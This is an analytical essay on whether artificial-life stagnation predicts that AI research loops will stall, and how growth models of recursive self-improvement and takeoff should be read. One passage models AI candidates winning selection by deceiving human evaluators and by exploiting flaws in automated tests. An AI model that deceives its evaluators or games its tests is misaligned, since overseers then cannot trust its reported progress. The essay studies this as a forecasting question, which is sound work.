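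## Where does the comparison between artificial life and AI research break down?

The fourth premise is that AI research loops add nothing that removes the causes of stagnation. It is the easiest to attack because these loops differ from artificial life in many ways, and one important difference could be enough to refute it. Existing runs can't show whether the premise is true, since they are short and still depend on people. The case therefore rests largely on theory and on results from neighbouring fields.

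### Changes made for a reason

Unlike blind mutation, a language model can read a program before changing it. This matters because nearly all possible programs crash or loop forever. Harris calculates that the number of programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. A language model avoids most of these programs because it writes code that resembles working code.

Blind mutation also holds a population back after it has found a good design, because it keeps damaging the offspring. Harris works this out for a case in which fitness falls away from a single peak in a bell curve. The average fitness of the population settles at

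peak fitness × [2 / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))]^(d/2)

where d is the number of traits that can vary and ν is the variance of the mutations divided by the squared width of the peak. If ν is 1, a population with one trait settles at 62 percent of the peak. With ten traits, it settles below 1 percent. A low, broad peak can therefore beat a high, narrow one, and experiments with viruses have confirmed this. A proposer that can tell which changes would break a design largely avoids this cost.

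Harris built a different model for AIs that design their own successors. The possible programs form an endless tree, and the branches from each program lead to the successors it might design. The population changes by the rule

yₙ(t + 1) = Qₙₘ × fₘ × yₘ(t)

where m is the parent of n, and y is the amount of each program in the population. Q is the probability that m designs n, which depends only on m's own code. The fitness f is the amount of computing power that people give to m's descendants. Programs cannot return to an earlier design, exchange ideas, or adjust how they design successors after seeing what other programs have done.

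Even here, progress isn't guaranteed. If every program designs one successor that is worse than itself, fitness can fall towards zero, because people have nothing better to run. Current fitness is also a poor guide to long-term success. Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's line is three times as large as B's. After three generations, A's line is still at 3 while B's has reached 4, and after ten B's has reached 512. Harris therefore judges a program by the long-run growth rate of its whole line, which is 1 for A and 2 for B.

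Harris proves that average fitness approaches the highest reachable level if fitness has an upper bound and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which only makes further copies. The locked copies preserve the fitness the population has reached, and the fittest of them outgrow everything else. There may be no program that attains the highest level. In one of Harris's examples, successive designs have fitness 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, so a better design always exists but none reaches 1. If fitness has no upper bound, the average reaches arbitrarily high values, though a large share of the population may be useless at any given time.

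These results weaken the argument less than one might expect. The tree is directed in that it never runs backwards, but nothing in the model makes designs tend to improve. The theorem would also hold for programs that designed their successors at random, provided they also made locked copies. The maximum fitness depends on which designs are reachable, and the model takes that as given. So the model shows how a loop can avoid getting worse, but not whether reasoned proposals keep it from running out of improvements. It also leaves out learning from earlier attempts, which can help a language model or, as in chip design, mislead it.

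### A head start from the human record

Tierra's ancestor could only copy itself, whereas a language model starts out trained on much of what people have written, including solutions to many problems that a blind search would have to solve again. It can also judge to some extent what is interesting, an ability *OMNI* relies on.

The drawback is that a training set contains a fixed amount of information. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes and colleagues think developers may soon run out of high-quality text and images. A system would then, in their view, have to create its own explanations, test them against evidence, and discard the ones that fail. If a loop only recombines what its model learned in training, the head start just delays stagnation.

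But the postponement could be long, because people have not come close to combining everything they know. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Specialists already had access to each part of that work, but nobody had combined the parts this way. A fixed stock of knowledge can therefore yield major discoveries long after people have stopped adding to it. There is still a limit, and nobody has a good way to estimate how far away it is.

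### Answers that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the clearest cases of AI going beyond what people had found, and its evaluators are unusually strict. The Jacobian conjecture is about maps that use polynomials to turn one point into another. The Jacobian determinant measures how such a map changes volumes close to each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the map can be reversed, so no two points end up in the same place. In July 2026, Alpöge announced a counterexample in three dimensions:

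F(x, y, z) = ( (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy),
y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy),
2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all map to (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this by hand. At the second point, for instance, 1 + xy is −1/2, and the first coordinate of the result is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. The conjecture is still open in two dimensions.

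In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map with a proof assistant, a program that verifies every step of a mathematical argument. They report that the mathematician Akhil Mathew prompted the question and that work by the AI system Claude Fable led to the map. People could have found the map much earlier. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, a user of a mathematics website said in 2017 that, for all anyone knew, a smart undergraduate could write down a counterexample.

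Trying formulas at random would almost certainly have failed, though. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao counts 1,299 equations that the coefficients of such a map would have to satisfy. The map is made up of three polynomials, each with 120 coefficients, so there are only 360 to adjust. A map that satisfies most of the equations but not all of them is not a counterexample, so the task resembles the Avida experiment that rewarded only EQU, in which all 50 populations failed. The discovery of a counterexample is therefore good evidence that a knowledgeable proposer can sometimes succeed without the rewarded stepping stones that blind mutation needed.

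The Riemann proof shows how a research loop with a strict evaluator can keep building on results that no person has followed, without errors piling up. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that Alpöge released the proof without a paper, as code for the proof assistant Lean. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. According to Torres, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library certified within a day that the code proves the hypothesis. They did not have to understand the proof to do this.

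Still, a proof checker only confirms that a statement is true, not that it was worth proving. Mathew suggested the Jacobian problem, and Bernhard Riemann formulated his hypothesis in 1859. People set these problems in advance, just as they wrote the hardest tasks on an Avida list. Alpöge also guided Claude for months, although most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The discoveries show that progress on given problems can go very far, but they are much weaker evidence that a loop would keep finding good problems by itself.

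A larger difficulty is that much of AI research has no comparable checker. A program can measure how fast code runs, but testing whether a training method works on the largest models may be very expensive. No test can certify that a research direction is promising. The agents that worked on open-ended questions had an AI reviewer, but experts still rejected their papers.

When people judge the candidates instead, they may reward persuasion. Harris models this by making fitness the sum of two independent parts, capability and deception of the human evaluators. A system with capability 4 and deception 3 then beats an honest one with capability 6. With bounded fitness and locked copies, the population eventually maximizes capability as well as deception, but until then a rising score may reflect either one. Harris notes that automated tests remove the reward for deceiving people. Candidates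 can still exploit flaws in the tests, however.

### What comes in from outside

Most artificial worlds receive nothing from outside once a run has started, while AI research constantly receives new data, new people and more computing power. A defender of the comparison can answer that a research loop that needs these inputs isn't closed.

Only some of the inputs to AI research make it depend on people. A closed loop does without people's ideas, but it may still use energy, computers and observations of the world. Life on Earth runs on sunlight, and Lenski's bacteria get fresh sugar every day, but the sunlight and sugar don't supply the adaptations. If an AI system designs an experiment, runs it and learns from the result, it has gained knowledge that was not in its training data, and no person had to supply the idea. Tierra's programs could not learn this way, because their world contained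 little besides each other. Access to the real world is therefore a real difference between the two, and it doesn't make an AI research loop dependent on people's ideas.

More computing power does not make a loop open either, but a loop may need ever more of it to keep making progress. If AI research scales as poorly as Geb did, a loop would slow down once its owners could no longer multiply their computing power, even with unlimited data.

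It makes sense to count people's contributions when forecasting what laboratories will achieve over the next few years, because researchers still work there and choose the goals. But someone who expects a takeoff because AI will replace the researchers cannot also rely on those researchers to supply the loop with ideas, so the defender's answer succeeds for the takeoff forecast.

### Human culture as a loop that kept going

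Human science as a whole is a closed loop of sorts, because no one outside humanity supplies it with ideas. Yet it has not obviously run out of discoveries, which makes it the best counterexample to the claim that loops without outside ideas must stagnate.

In *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution*, Borg, Buskell and colleagues argue that artificial life researchers should study culture as a second example of open-ended evolution alongside genes. By culture they mean information that individuals learn from each other. It can grow "wide", when people start new traditions, or "tall", when they build on old ones. For example, people who catch fish by hitting them with rocks might tie a fibre to the rock to get it back, then use several such lines at once, and eventually knot the fibres into a net. A separate tradition that began with sticks might lead to spears and spear-throwers. Borg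 and colleagues suspect that open-endedness needs both kinds of growth, partly because separate traditions can combine into something new.

Other apes have culture too, but theirs seems to be bounded. On one theory, a chimpanzee that appears to copy a technique has mostly reinvented it. Other chimpanzees draw its attention to the right place or object, but the technique is one that any able-bodied chimpanzee could have worked out, so each generation ends up with the same repertoire. Borg and colleagues know of one experiment with captive apes that may be an exception. Humans can copy the know-how itself, including steps they would never have discovered alone, so the next person can start from there. If this account is right, our lineage moved from bounded to unbounded culture within the last few million years, or perhaps only the last few hundred thousand.

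A rough calculation shows how much passing on knowledge could matter. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, assumes that a brain makes two learning steps per second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. In most animals, death erases nearly all of this learning. If humans pass on even 1/10,000 of it, about 100,000 learning steps still accumulate through culture for each step of evolution. These figures are guesses, but the result would still be large if they were wrong by a factor of a hundred.

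A frozen language model that starts every attempt afresh is a little like the chimpanzee, because it can only return to what its training already put within reach. An archive, or further training on past results, lets it build on earlier work. The comparison therefore suggests testing whether a loop gets further than the same model would with the same number of fresh attempts. On chip design, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve mostly got no further. The agents that shared code changes did better than agents that evolved without sharing, which looks more like tall growth. So current loops can accumulate some knowledge, but not reliably.

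Human culture also includes billions of people who have different experiences and disagree about what is worth doing. A loop may lack this variety, since copies of one model may all miss the same idea. The belief that human culture is open-ended rests partly on impression. Borg and colleagues describe culture as apparently unbounded and leave open whether the activity statistics that Bedau and others designed would detect its patterns of growth.

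### A plateau above human level

Artificial life researchers want evolution that never stops producing new things. Many forecasts about AI require much less, only that AI become better than people at AI research before it levels off. An argument that progress must eventually end does not count against these forecasts.

AlphaGo shows that a bounded process can end far above human level. It improved by playing against itself under fixed rules. Go has finitely many positions, which limits how well anyone can play, but AlphaGo beat the best human players long before that limit mattered. Hughes and colleagues stress that this success was narrow. The rules of the game kept the search manageable, and self-play of this kind cannot by itself produce science that combines insights from distant fields.

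Artificial life is a less reliable guide to where a plateau is likely to be. The programs that Standish measured in Tierra never became even twice as complex as their hand-written ancestor. If AI research loops also stalled close to their starting point, they would stall near the level of the human work they learned from. The mathematics results are evidence against this for problems with a strict checker. For open-ended research, the rejected papers suggest that the models tested had not even reached the level of good human researchers.

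The difference in aims therefore limits what the argument can prove, but it doesn't show that AI will surpass human researchers. Ruling out a takeoff would require evidence about how capable AI would become before its progress levelled off, and artificial life provides little that would carry over to a system with such a different starting point.

### What can an analogy with evolution prove?

People have drawn opposite conclusions about AI from the same evolutionary history. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, argued that a small biological difference between chimpanzees and humans produced an enormous difference in ability, so AI might also improve abruptly. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting for such abilities until recently, whereas developers try to make AI useful at every stage, so AI progress should be smoother.

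Pope objects to such analogies in general. He argues that human abilities took off because culture preserved what each generation learned, which removed a bottleneck specific to evolution. AI developers do not train billions of learners and then throw away what they learned, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump. He still considers a fast takeoff possible if AI contributes to AI research or seeks out its own training data, but he regards these as different mechanisms and would study them directly.

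Pope was arguing against people who expect a sudden leap, but his standard applies equally to people who expect a plateau. Tierra's stagnation is a reason to expect an AI laboratory to stagnate only if the same mechanism operates in both. Some mechanisms clearly can, since a research loop may also run out of tasks or reward the wrong thing, but others depend on blind mutation or a tiny memory. Once someone has identified a shared mechanism, the forecast should rest on evidence about that mechanism in AI, with Tierra as an illustration.

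A selection effect also complicates the comparison with nature. Life on Earth and human culture are the two familiar cases of open-ended evolution, and both led to people who can think about them. If either had stalled early, nobody would be here to count it as a failure. Researchers can, however, observe an artificial world whether it succeeds or fails. These natural successes therefore show that open-ended processes are possible, but they are weak evidence of how often a new one would succeed.

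### Which differences weaken the argument most?

The difference in aims does the most damage to the argument as a forecast, because it applies even if all four premises are true.

The best evidence against the fourth premise is that a knowledgeable proposer combined with a strict checker has solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. At least two of the known causes of stagnation, missing stepping stones and faulty rewards, are therefore much weaker in fields where a computer can check the answer. Neither the proposer nor the checker is enough alone, since Harris's model shows that self-design guarantees nothing without further conditions, and Avida's exact tests for EQU did not help populations that had no stepping stones.

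The head start from human knowledge probably matters a great deal in practice, but its size is unknown. Human culture is a good reason to doubt that every closed loop must stagnate, but the example applies only to AI systems that can accumulate knowledge and choose problems about as well as a scientific community does. The weakest objection is that AI research receives new human ideas, because full automation would end that inflow. The argument for stagnation therefore remains largely convincing for closed loops that have no reliable test of their work and must choose their own next problem.

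## What should the stagnation evidence change in takeoff forecasts?

*Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea of a takeoff to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good wrote that a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. The explosion would not follow if each improvement made the next one much harder to find, as happened in Avida and in Lenski's flasks. Two growth models from 2026 give the threshold at which this increasing difficulty prevents an explosion. We can use them to ask which part of a forecast the causes of stagnation would affect.

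### When feedback speeds itself up

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, build their model around algorithmic efficiency, A. If a new method lets a company train an equally capable model with half the computing power, A doubles. The rate at which A rises is Ȧ. Now suppose that A goes up by 1 percent while the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. The percentage by which Ȧ then changes is its total elasticity, E. If E is constant,

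Ȧ = kA^E

for some positive constant k. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

Ȧ/A = kA^(E − 1)

The exponent E − 1 determines whether growth slows down or speeds up as A rises:

| Total elasticity E | Growth rate after A has risen 16-fold | Regime |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A quarter of the original rate | Fizzling out |
| 1 | Unchanged | Exponential growth |
| 1.5 | Four times the original rate | Self-sustaining acceleration |

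Growth that "fizzles out" can continue without reaching a ceiling. If E is 0.5, A eventually grows like the square of time. The power law for Lenski's bacteria satisfies the same equation with an E of about −9.5, and even that curve has no upper limit. A constant E of 1.5 would take A to infinity in finite time. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect elasticities to stay constant, so E can be above 1 for a while and then fall.

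E has two parts. The first is the direct effect of earlier discoveries, which can make later ones easier or harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, economists have estimated this effect at well below 1. The second part is the feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI more capable and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Its strength is the product of the elasticities of those two effects. For example, if the direct part is 0.4 and the elasticities in the loop are 0.5 and 0.8, then E is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and growth fades. If the elasticity of research to AI capability doubles, E rises to 1.2 and growth accelerates.

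### How strong the loop is now

To compare the condition with data, Cunningham and colleagues rearrange it into three factors:

return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs, such as staff and computing power. They estimate that efficiency and inputs have each roughly tripled every year, so this factor is about 1. They measure capability as e to the power of Epoch AI's index. This makes the last factor about 6.5, so doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the product of the three factors to exceed 1, the middle factor must be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Each additional point on the index must therefore make research more than about 15 percent more productive.

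They estimate that the productivity gain has recently been about 9 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. For the gain since then, they use the fourfold estimate by Anthropic's staff, although they too think it is very likely too high. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. At 15 percent per point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

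On these numbers, AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the result depends heavily on the inputs. The 9 percent return is an average, and according to the paper the return has been rising. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last eight points, the recent return would be 19 percent, which is above the threshold. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold, which would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the average return. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding with AI grew 100-fold in six months. If research inputs are growing faster than the paper assumes, the threshold is higher.

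In a note for METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That seems right. The calculation is useful mostly because it shows what companies would need to measure.

The condition also assumes that computing power is fixed, but companies are adding more. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips. AI progress can therefore speed up even if E stays below 1, as long as companies can keep buying chips.

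### Narrow progress and short spurts

Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter for the rest of the economy. The condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms involves only narrow capabilities. For broad capabilities to accelerate too, they must keep benefiting from better algorithms.

The model includes this as an extra term, the percentage change in that benefit for each 1 percent rise in A. Suppose E is 1.2 and the extra term is −0.3. Algorithmic progress accelerates because E is above 1, but progress in broad capabilities does not, because the sum is only 0.9. Cunningham and colleagues consider a narrow acceleration more likely in the near term, mainly in fields where answers are easy to check. This fits the results from research loops, which have done well at mathematics and writing fast code but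 badly at open-ended research questions.

Algorithms themselves can also progress unevenly. Suppose that training a model involves two processes whose computing costs add up, and that AI can improve only the second. Overall efficiency is then

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If A₁ and A₂ are both 2, then A is 1. Making the second process ten times as efficient raises A to 1.8, and making it infinitely efficient raises A only to 2. Progress looks rapid at first and then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. The fraction Lm/(L + m) in Channon's formula for Geb is the same expression with different letters. A spurt can also end because a process is close to its own limit. Code that already uses a processor at 50 percent efficiency can become at most twice as fast.

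### A frontier that gets harder to push

Burtsev describes self-amplification with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa/σ

Capability, x, is the logarithm of how much cheaper a fixed set of research tasks has become. The gain a measures how strongly a rise in x could raise the productivity of later research, and the factor χ is the share of this gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. The hardness σ measures how quickly direct improvements become less productive as x rises. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to a larger one in later development cycles, and if R is below 1, the effect fades. If x is the logarithm of A and we ignore delays, E equals 1 + χa − σ, so E is above 1 exactly when R is.

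Burtsev's main scenarios assume a finite frontier, which here lies at x = 1. Hardness is then σ = 2/(1 − x), which grows without limit as x approaches 1. Suppose χa stays at 4. Then

R = 4 ÷ [2/(1 − x)] = 2(1 − x)

In this example the speed of progress, relative to its starting value, is (1 − x)² × e^(4x), or (1 − x)² without feedback:

| Capability x | R | Speed with feedback | Speed without feedback |
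|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.53 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.26 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.01 |

The acceleration is real, but it ends at x = 0.5, where R reaches 1. Progress at x = 0.75 is still faster than at the start, so someone who compared only those two moments would think the loop was still getting stronger.

Burtsev also includes the delay before an improvement returns as better research. If R is 2 and a cycle takes half a year, an extra improvement can at most double every half year, however fast the research in between is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) similarly shows that growth can reach infinity in finite time only if the time per cycle shrinks rapidly towards zero. It also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite, a possibility usually missing from the debate.

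Two features of Burtsev's model are reasons not to read too much into one stalled loop. First, the frontier is specific to a research paradigm, so a new architecture can move it outwards and start another period of acceleration. Second, several laboratories can be self-amplifying together even if none of them is on its own. If two laboratories each have an R of 0.7 and each also passes on improvements worth 0.4 to the other, their joint R is 1.1.

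### Which terms would the causes of stagnation change?

Neither model draws on artificial life, and the experiments in Avida or Chromaria did not measure these terms. The matches below are therefore inferences from what each cause did:

| Cause of stagnation | Term it would probably change | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Unrewarded stepping stones | Higher σ | The next useful change is further away |
| A world that runs out of opportunities | A nearer frontier | Nothing is left to improve |
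| Entry conditions that are too strict or missing | Lower χ | The evaluator rejects useful changes or keeps harmful ones |
| Rewards for the wrong thing | Lower χ | Scores rise without real improvement |
| Too little computing power | Higher σ, and lower a if experiments run short | Each step needs more resources |
| A fixed encoding or a fixed language model | A nearer frontier | Some improvements are out of reach |
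| Past attempts that mislead the proposer | Lower a | Experience does not lead to better proposals |

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) supports the match for fixed encodings. It argues that a self-improving coding agent faces diminishing returns if the set of changes it can reach stays fixed and quality has an upper bound, and that it escapes them only if the set keeps growing fast enough. It also warns that the set can grow even when the language model is frozen, because an agent can write itself new tools.

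Most of the causes in the table make improvement harder or bring the frontier nearer. Artificial life is much weaker evidence about a, the strength of the feedback, because it had hardly any feedback. Mutations in Tierra and Avida stayed random however good the programs became. Both models already predict a slowdown when a system has diminishing returns and almost no feedback, so the stagnation of these worlds is not evidence of whether the feedback in AI research is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

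The stagnation evidence may still reveal a gap in the forecasts. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI researchers, human researchers and computing power all act on the existing stock of algorithms in the same way, which lets them use the history of human research to predict the returns to AI research. But during that history, people also wrote new benchmarks, dropped bad ones and decided which problems were worth working on. If AI replaces them but does this work less well, σ could be higher than the historical estimate. The loop might also run out of worthwhile problems, which the table lists as a cause of stagnation. Full automation could therefore strengthen the feedback and bring the frontier nearer at the same time. The models allow for this possibility, but their calibration does not account for it.

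### Do improvements get harder too quickly?

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) reviews more direct evidence on diminishing returns than artificial life can offer. They imagine AI doing all the research on AI software while the hardware stays fixed. Their key quantity, r, is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

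They explain it with a toy model in which one AI writes one paper a month, and each doubling of efficiency lets the same hardware run twice as many AIs. If the first three doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers, they take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fizzles out. If they need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers instead, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. Doublings would then keep speeding up until some physical limit intervened, and without a limit they would all fit into the first eight months. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only in the first, where the number of papers needed per doubling grows faster than the number of AIs.

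The dividing line is r = 1, and the estimates fall on both sides of it:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

These figures miss some kinds of progress, such as new capabilities and better scaffolds, so Eth and Davidson raise their best guess to between 1 and 4. They then lower it to between 0.5 and 2, because computing power was growing throughout the period the data cover. Researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware, and with fixed hardware there would be no new scales. The final range includes both a fizzle and an explosion. It doesn't contradict the 9 percent figure from Cunningham and colleagues, because it describes a fully automated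 loop and their figure describes research that people still lead.

A fizzle could still matter a great deal. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 0.7, each doubling takes about 35 percent longer than the last. The first five doublings take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so by this measure AI software becomes 32 times as good in ten months, even though progress keeps slowing.

### Can more thinking replace more experiments?

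A fully automated laboratory might have millions of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas. Whether this would stop the loop depends on how easily thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which measures how strongly a company changes its mix of computing power and staff when their relative price changes. If it is above 1, additional thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, but if it is below 1, additional thinking helps only up to a point, and the available computing power caps total research effort. The formula for growth spurts, in which one process holds back the other, corresponds to an elasticity of 0.5.

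Whitfill and Wu fitted two versions of their model to the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. In one version, research progress depends on total computing power. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so if wages doubled relative to the price of computing, a company would use about six times as much computing per employee. In the other version, progress depends on the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, and the estimated elasticity is −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that adding researchers doesn't help without more experiments.

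In the first version, an explosion is therefore possible if diminishing returns are mild enough, while in the second it would require ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible, because it would mean that human researchers alone could have set off an explosion.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions, so neither elasticity should change a forecast much. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, although the second version is supposed to measure how companies respond when that number changes. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate, that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development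 compute in 2024.

Forethought suggests several ways around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, careful researchers waste fewer experiments, and small runs can be used to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. But small runs can predict the effect of an improvement only if it behaves the same at every scale, and Cunningham and colleagues report that most past improvements helped large models more. In an extreme case they describe, capability equals T times the smaller of A and T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 10, capability can never exceed 100, however good the algorithms get.

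Geb slightly supports the pessimistic view, since neither a larger world nor larger brains could substitute for the other. But it is one artificial world, and its agents could not redesign their experiments to save resources.

### What the forecasters argue

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam expects fast progress but no explosion. He estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' figures of 9 and 15 percent imply a factor of only about 1.7, although Naam's chart refers to their model. If the other inputs are the same, Naam's range means that each point on the index adds about 1.5 to 3 percent to research productivity. Over 16 points, that makes researchers about 1.3 to 1.6 times as productive, whereas Anthropic's staff reported a factor of 4. In that case, the disagreement is mostly about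 how much to trust the staff's estimate.

*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarizes Naam's other reasons, which are that AI automates only short pieces of research, that returns diminish, and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Naam also saw no sign of acceleration in September, but that is harder to maintain now that METR has since estimated that Anthropic's index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom Smith also cites, accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. Smith is agnostic about whether an explosion will happen and doubts that it matters much, because AI may become superhuman at most things without one.

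The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues the other side most clearly. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he expects superintelligence by 2030. According to Smith, Patel's main reason is that AI research resembles mathematics. In both, persistence and connecting distant ideas help, and AI can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. In three years, AI went from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Stagnation is less of a worry where a strict checker exists, as it does for some parts of AI research, such as making training code faster. Patel's forecast depends on those parts being enough to reach superintelligence, or on the rest becoming checkable too.

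Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 percent chance that an AI would be able to build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. This forecasts automation but not acceleration, because an AI could build its successor unaided and still do so more slowly each time if E is below 1. The AI 2027 scenario by the AI Futures Project goes further and describes superintelligence emerging from recursive self-improvement in 2027.

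Several sceptics accept that AI improves AI but deny that much follows from it. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) expects a year or more of rapid progress without a fast takeoff. "Lossy" would suit a low χ in Burtsev's model, where much of the potential gain is lost before it reaches the next system. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* likewise expects periods of acceleration but probably no explosive loop. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the case for a singularity rests on poorly supported growth assumptions. The new models partly answer him by stating their assumptions openly, but their calibration is uncertain, so his objection still partly holds. Ege Erdil and two co-authors studied the returns to research in 2024 and, according to Whitfill and Wu, found mixed evidence that left returns high enough for an explosion possible.

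None of the arguments above depends on artificial life, and Cunningham and colleagues cite no work from that field. This is mostly reasonable, because forecasters have data on AI itself. But they have little data on loops that run without people, and artificial life researchers have run such loops for over thirty years.

### Why a curve alone cannot settle it

Some forecasts extrapolate a trend such as METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI can complete with a given reliability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such extrapolations with data on how companies use AI internally. At 80 percent reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the AI 2027 scenario, the ratios are 111 and 114. This is good evidence that benchmark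 tasks are easier than real research, but performance on real research could still rise quickly from a low level. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than predicted between June and October. This is more relevant to takeoff, but it covers only four months.

A further problem is that equal steps on a capability index need not be equal steps in ability, as *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out. A steady rise of ten points a year on Epoch's index is a straight line, but it becomes exponential growth if we plot e to the power of the index. We can't tell from the test scores which picture is right. Algorithmic efficiency avoids this problem because it is measured in computing power, so the condition for its acceleration is the same whichever capability scale a forecaster chooses.

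Artificial life suggests equal caution about curves that flatten, since some Avida populations rose far above the ceilings that researchers had fitted to them.

### The chance, the timing and the height

A takeoff forecast combines three estimates: how likely self-sustaining acceleration is, when AI will reach a given level, and how far it will get. One cause of stagnation can affect each estimate very differently. The table below applies Burtsev's model without delays. Progress starts at Burtsev's reference speed, at which it would take 24 years to reach x = 0.5 without feedback.

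| Case | R at the start | Years to x = 0.4 | Years to x = 0.8 | Highest x possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The earlier example (χa = 4) | 2 | 7 | 13 | 1 |
| Half the feedback (χa = 2) | 1 | 10 | 32 | 1 |
| Half the distance to the frontier | 1 | 16 | Never | 0.5 |
| No feedback | 0 | 16 | 96 | 1 |

The years are only illustrations, because nobody has measured the inputs. But the two middle cases start with the same R, which then falls, so neither ever amplifies itself. AI still reaches x = 0.8 after a few decades in one case but never does in the other. We could not distinguish these cases today even if we measured R perfectly.

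The stagnation evidence justifies at most a modest reduction in the estimated chance of a takeoff. The historical estimates of r already include the diminishing returns of AI research so far, so subtracting more because Tierra stagnated would count the same effect twice. The reduction should be larger for forecasts in which AI replaces the people who choose problems and correct the evaluators, because the historical estimates do not cover that change. It should also be larger for broad capabilities than for narrow ones with reliable tests.

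Artificial life gives little reason to move near-term dates, because people still work in the loop and can fix a bad evaluator or add harder tasks. Later dates are more sensitive. In the table, halving the feedback delays x = 0.4 by about three years and x = 0.8 by about nineteen. Weak evaluators or misleading histories could therefore greatly lengthen the path from human-level AI researchers to superintelligence without much changing when those researchers arrive.

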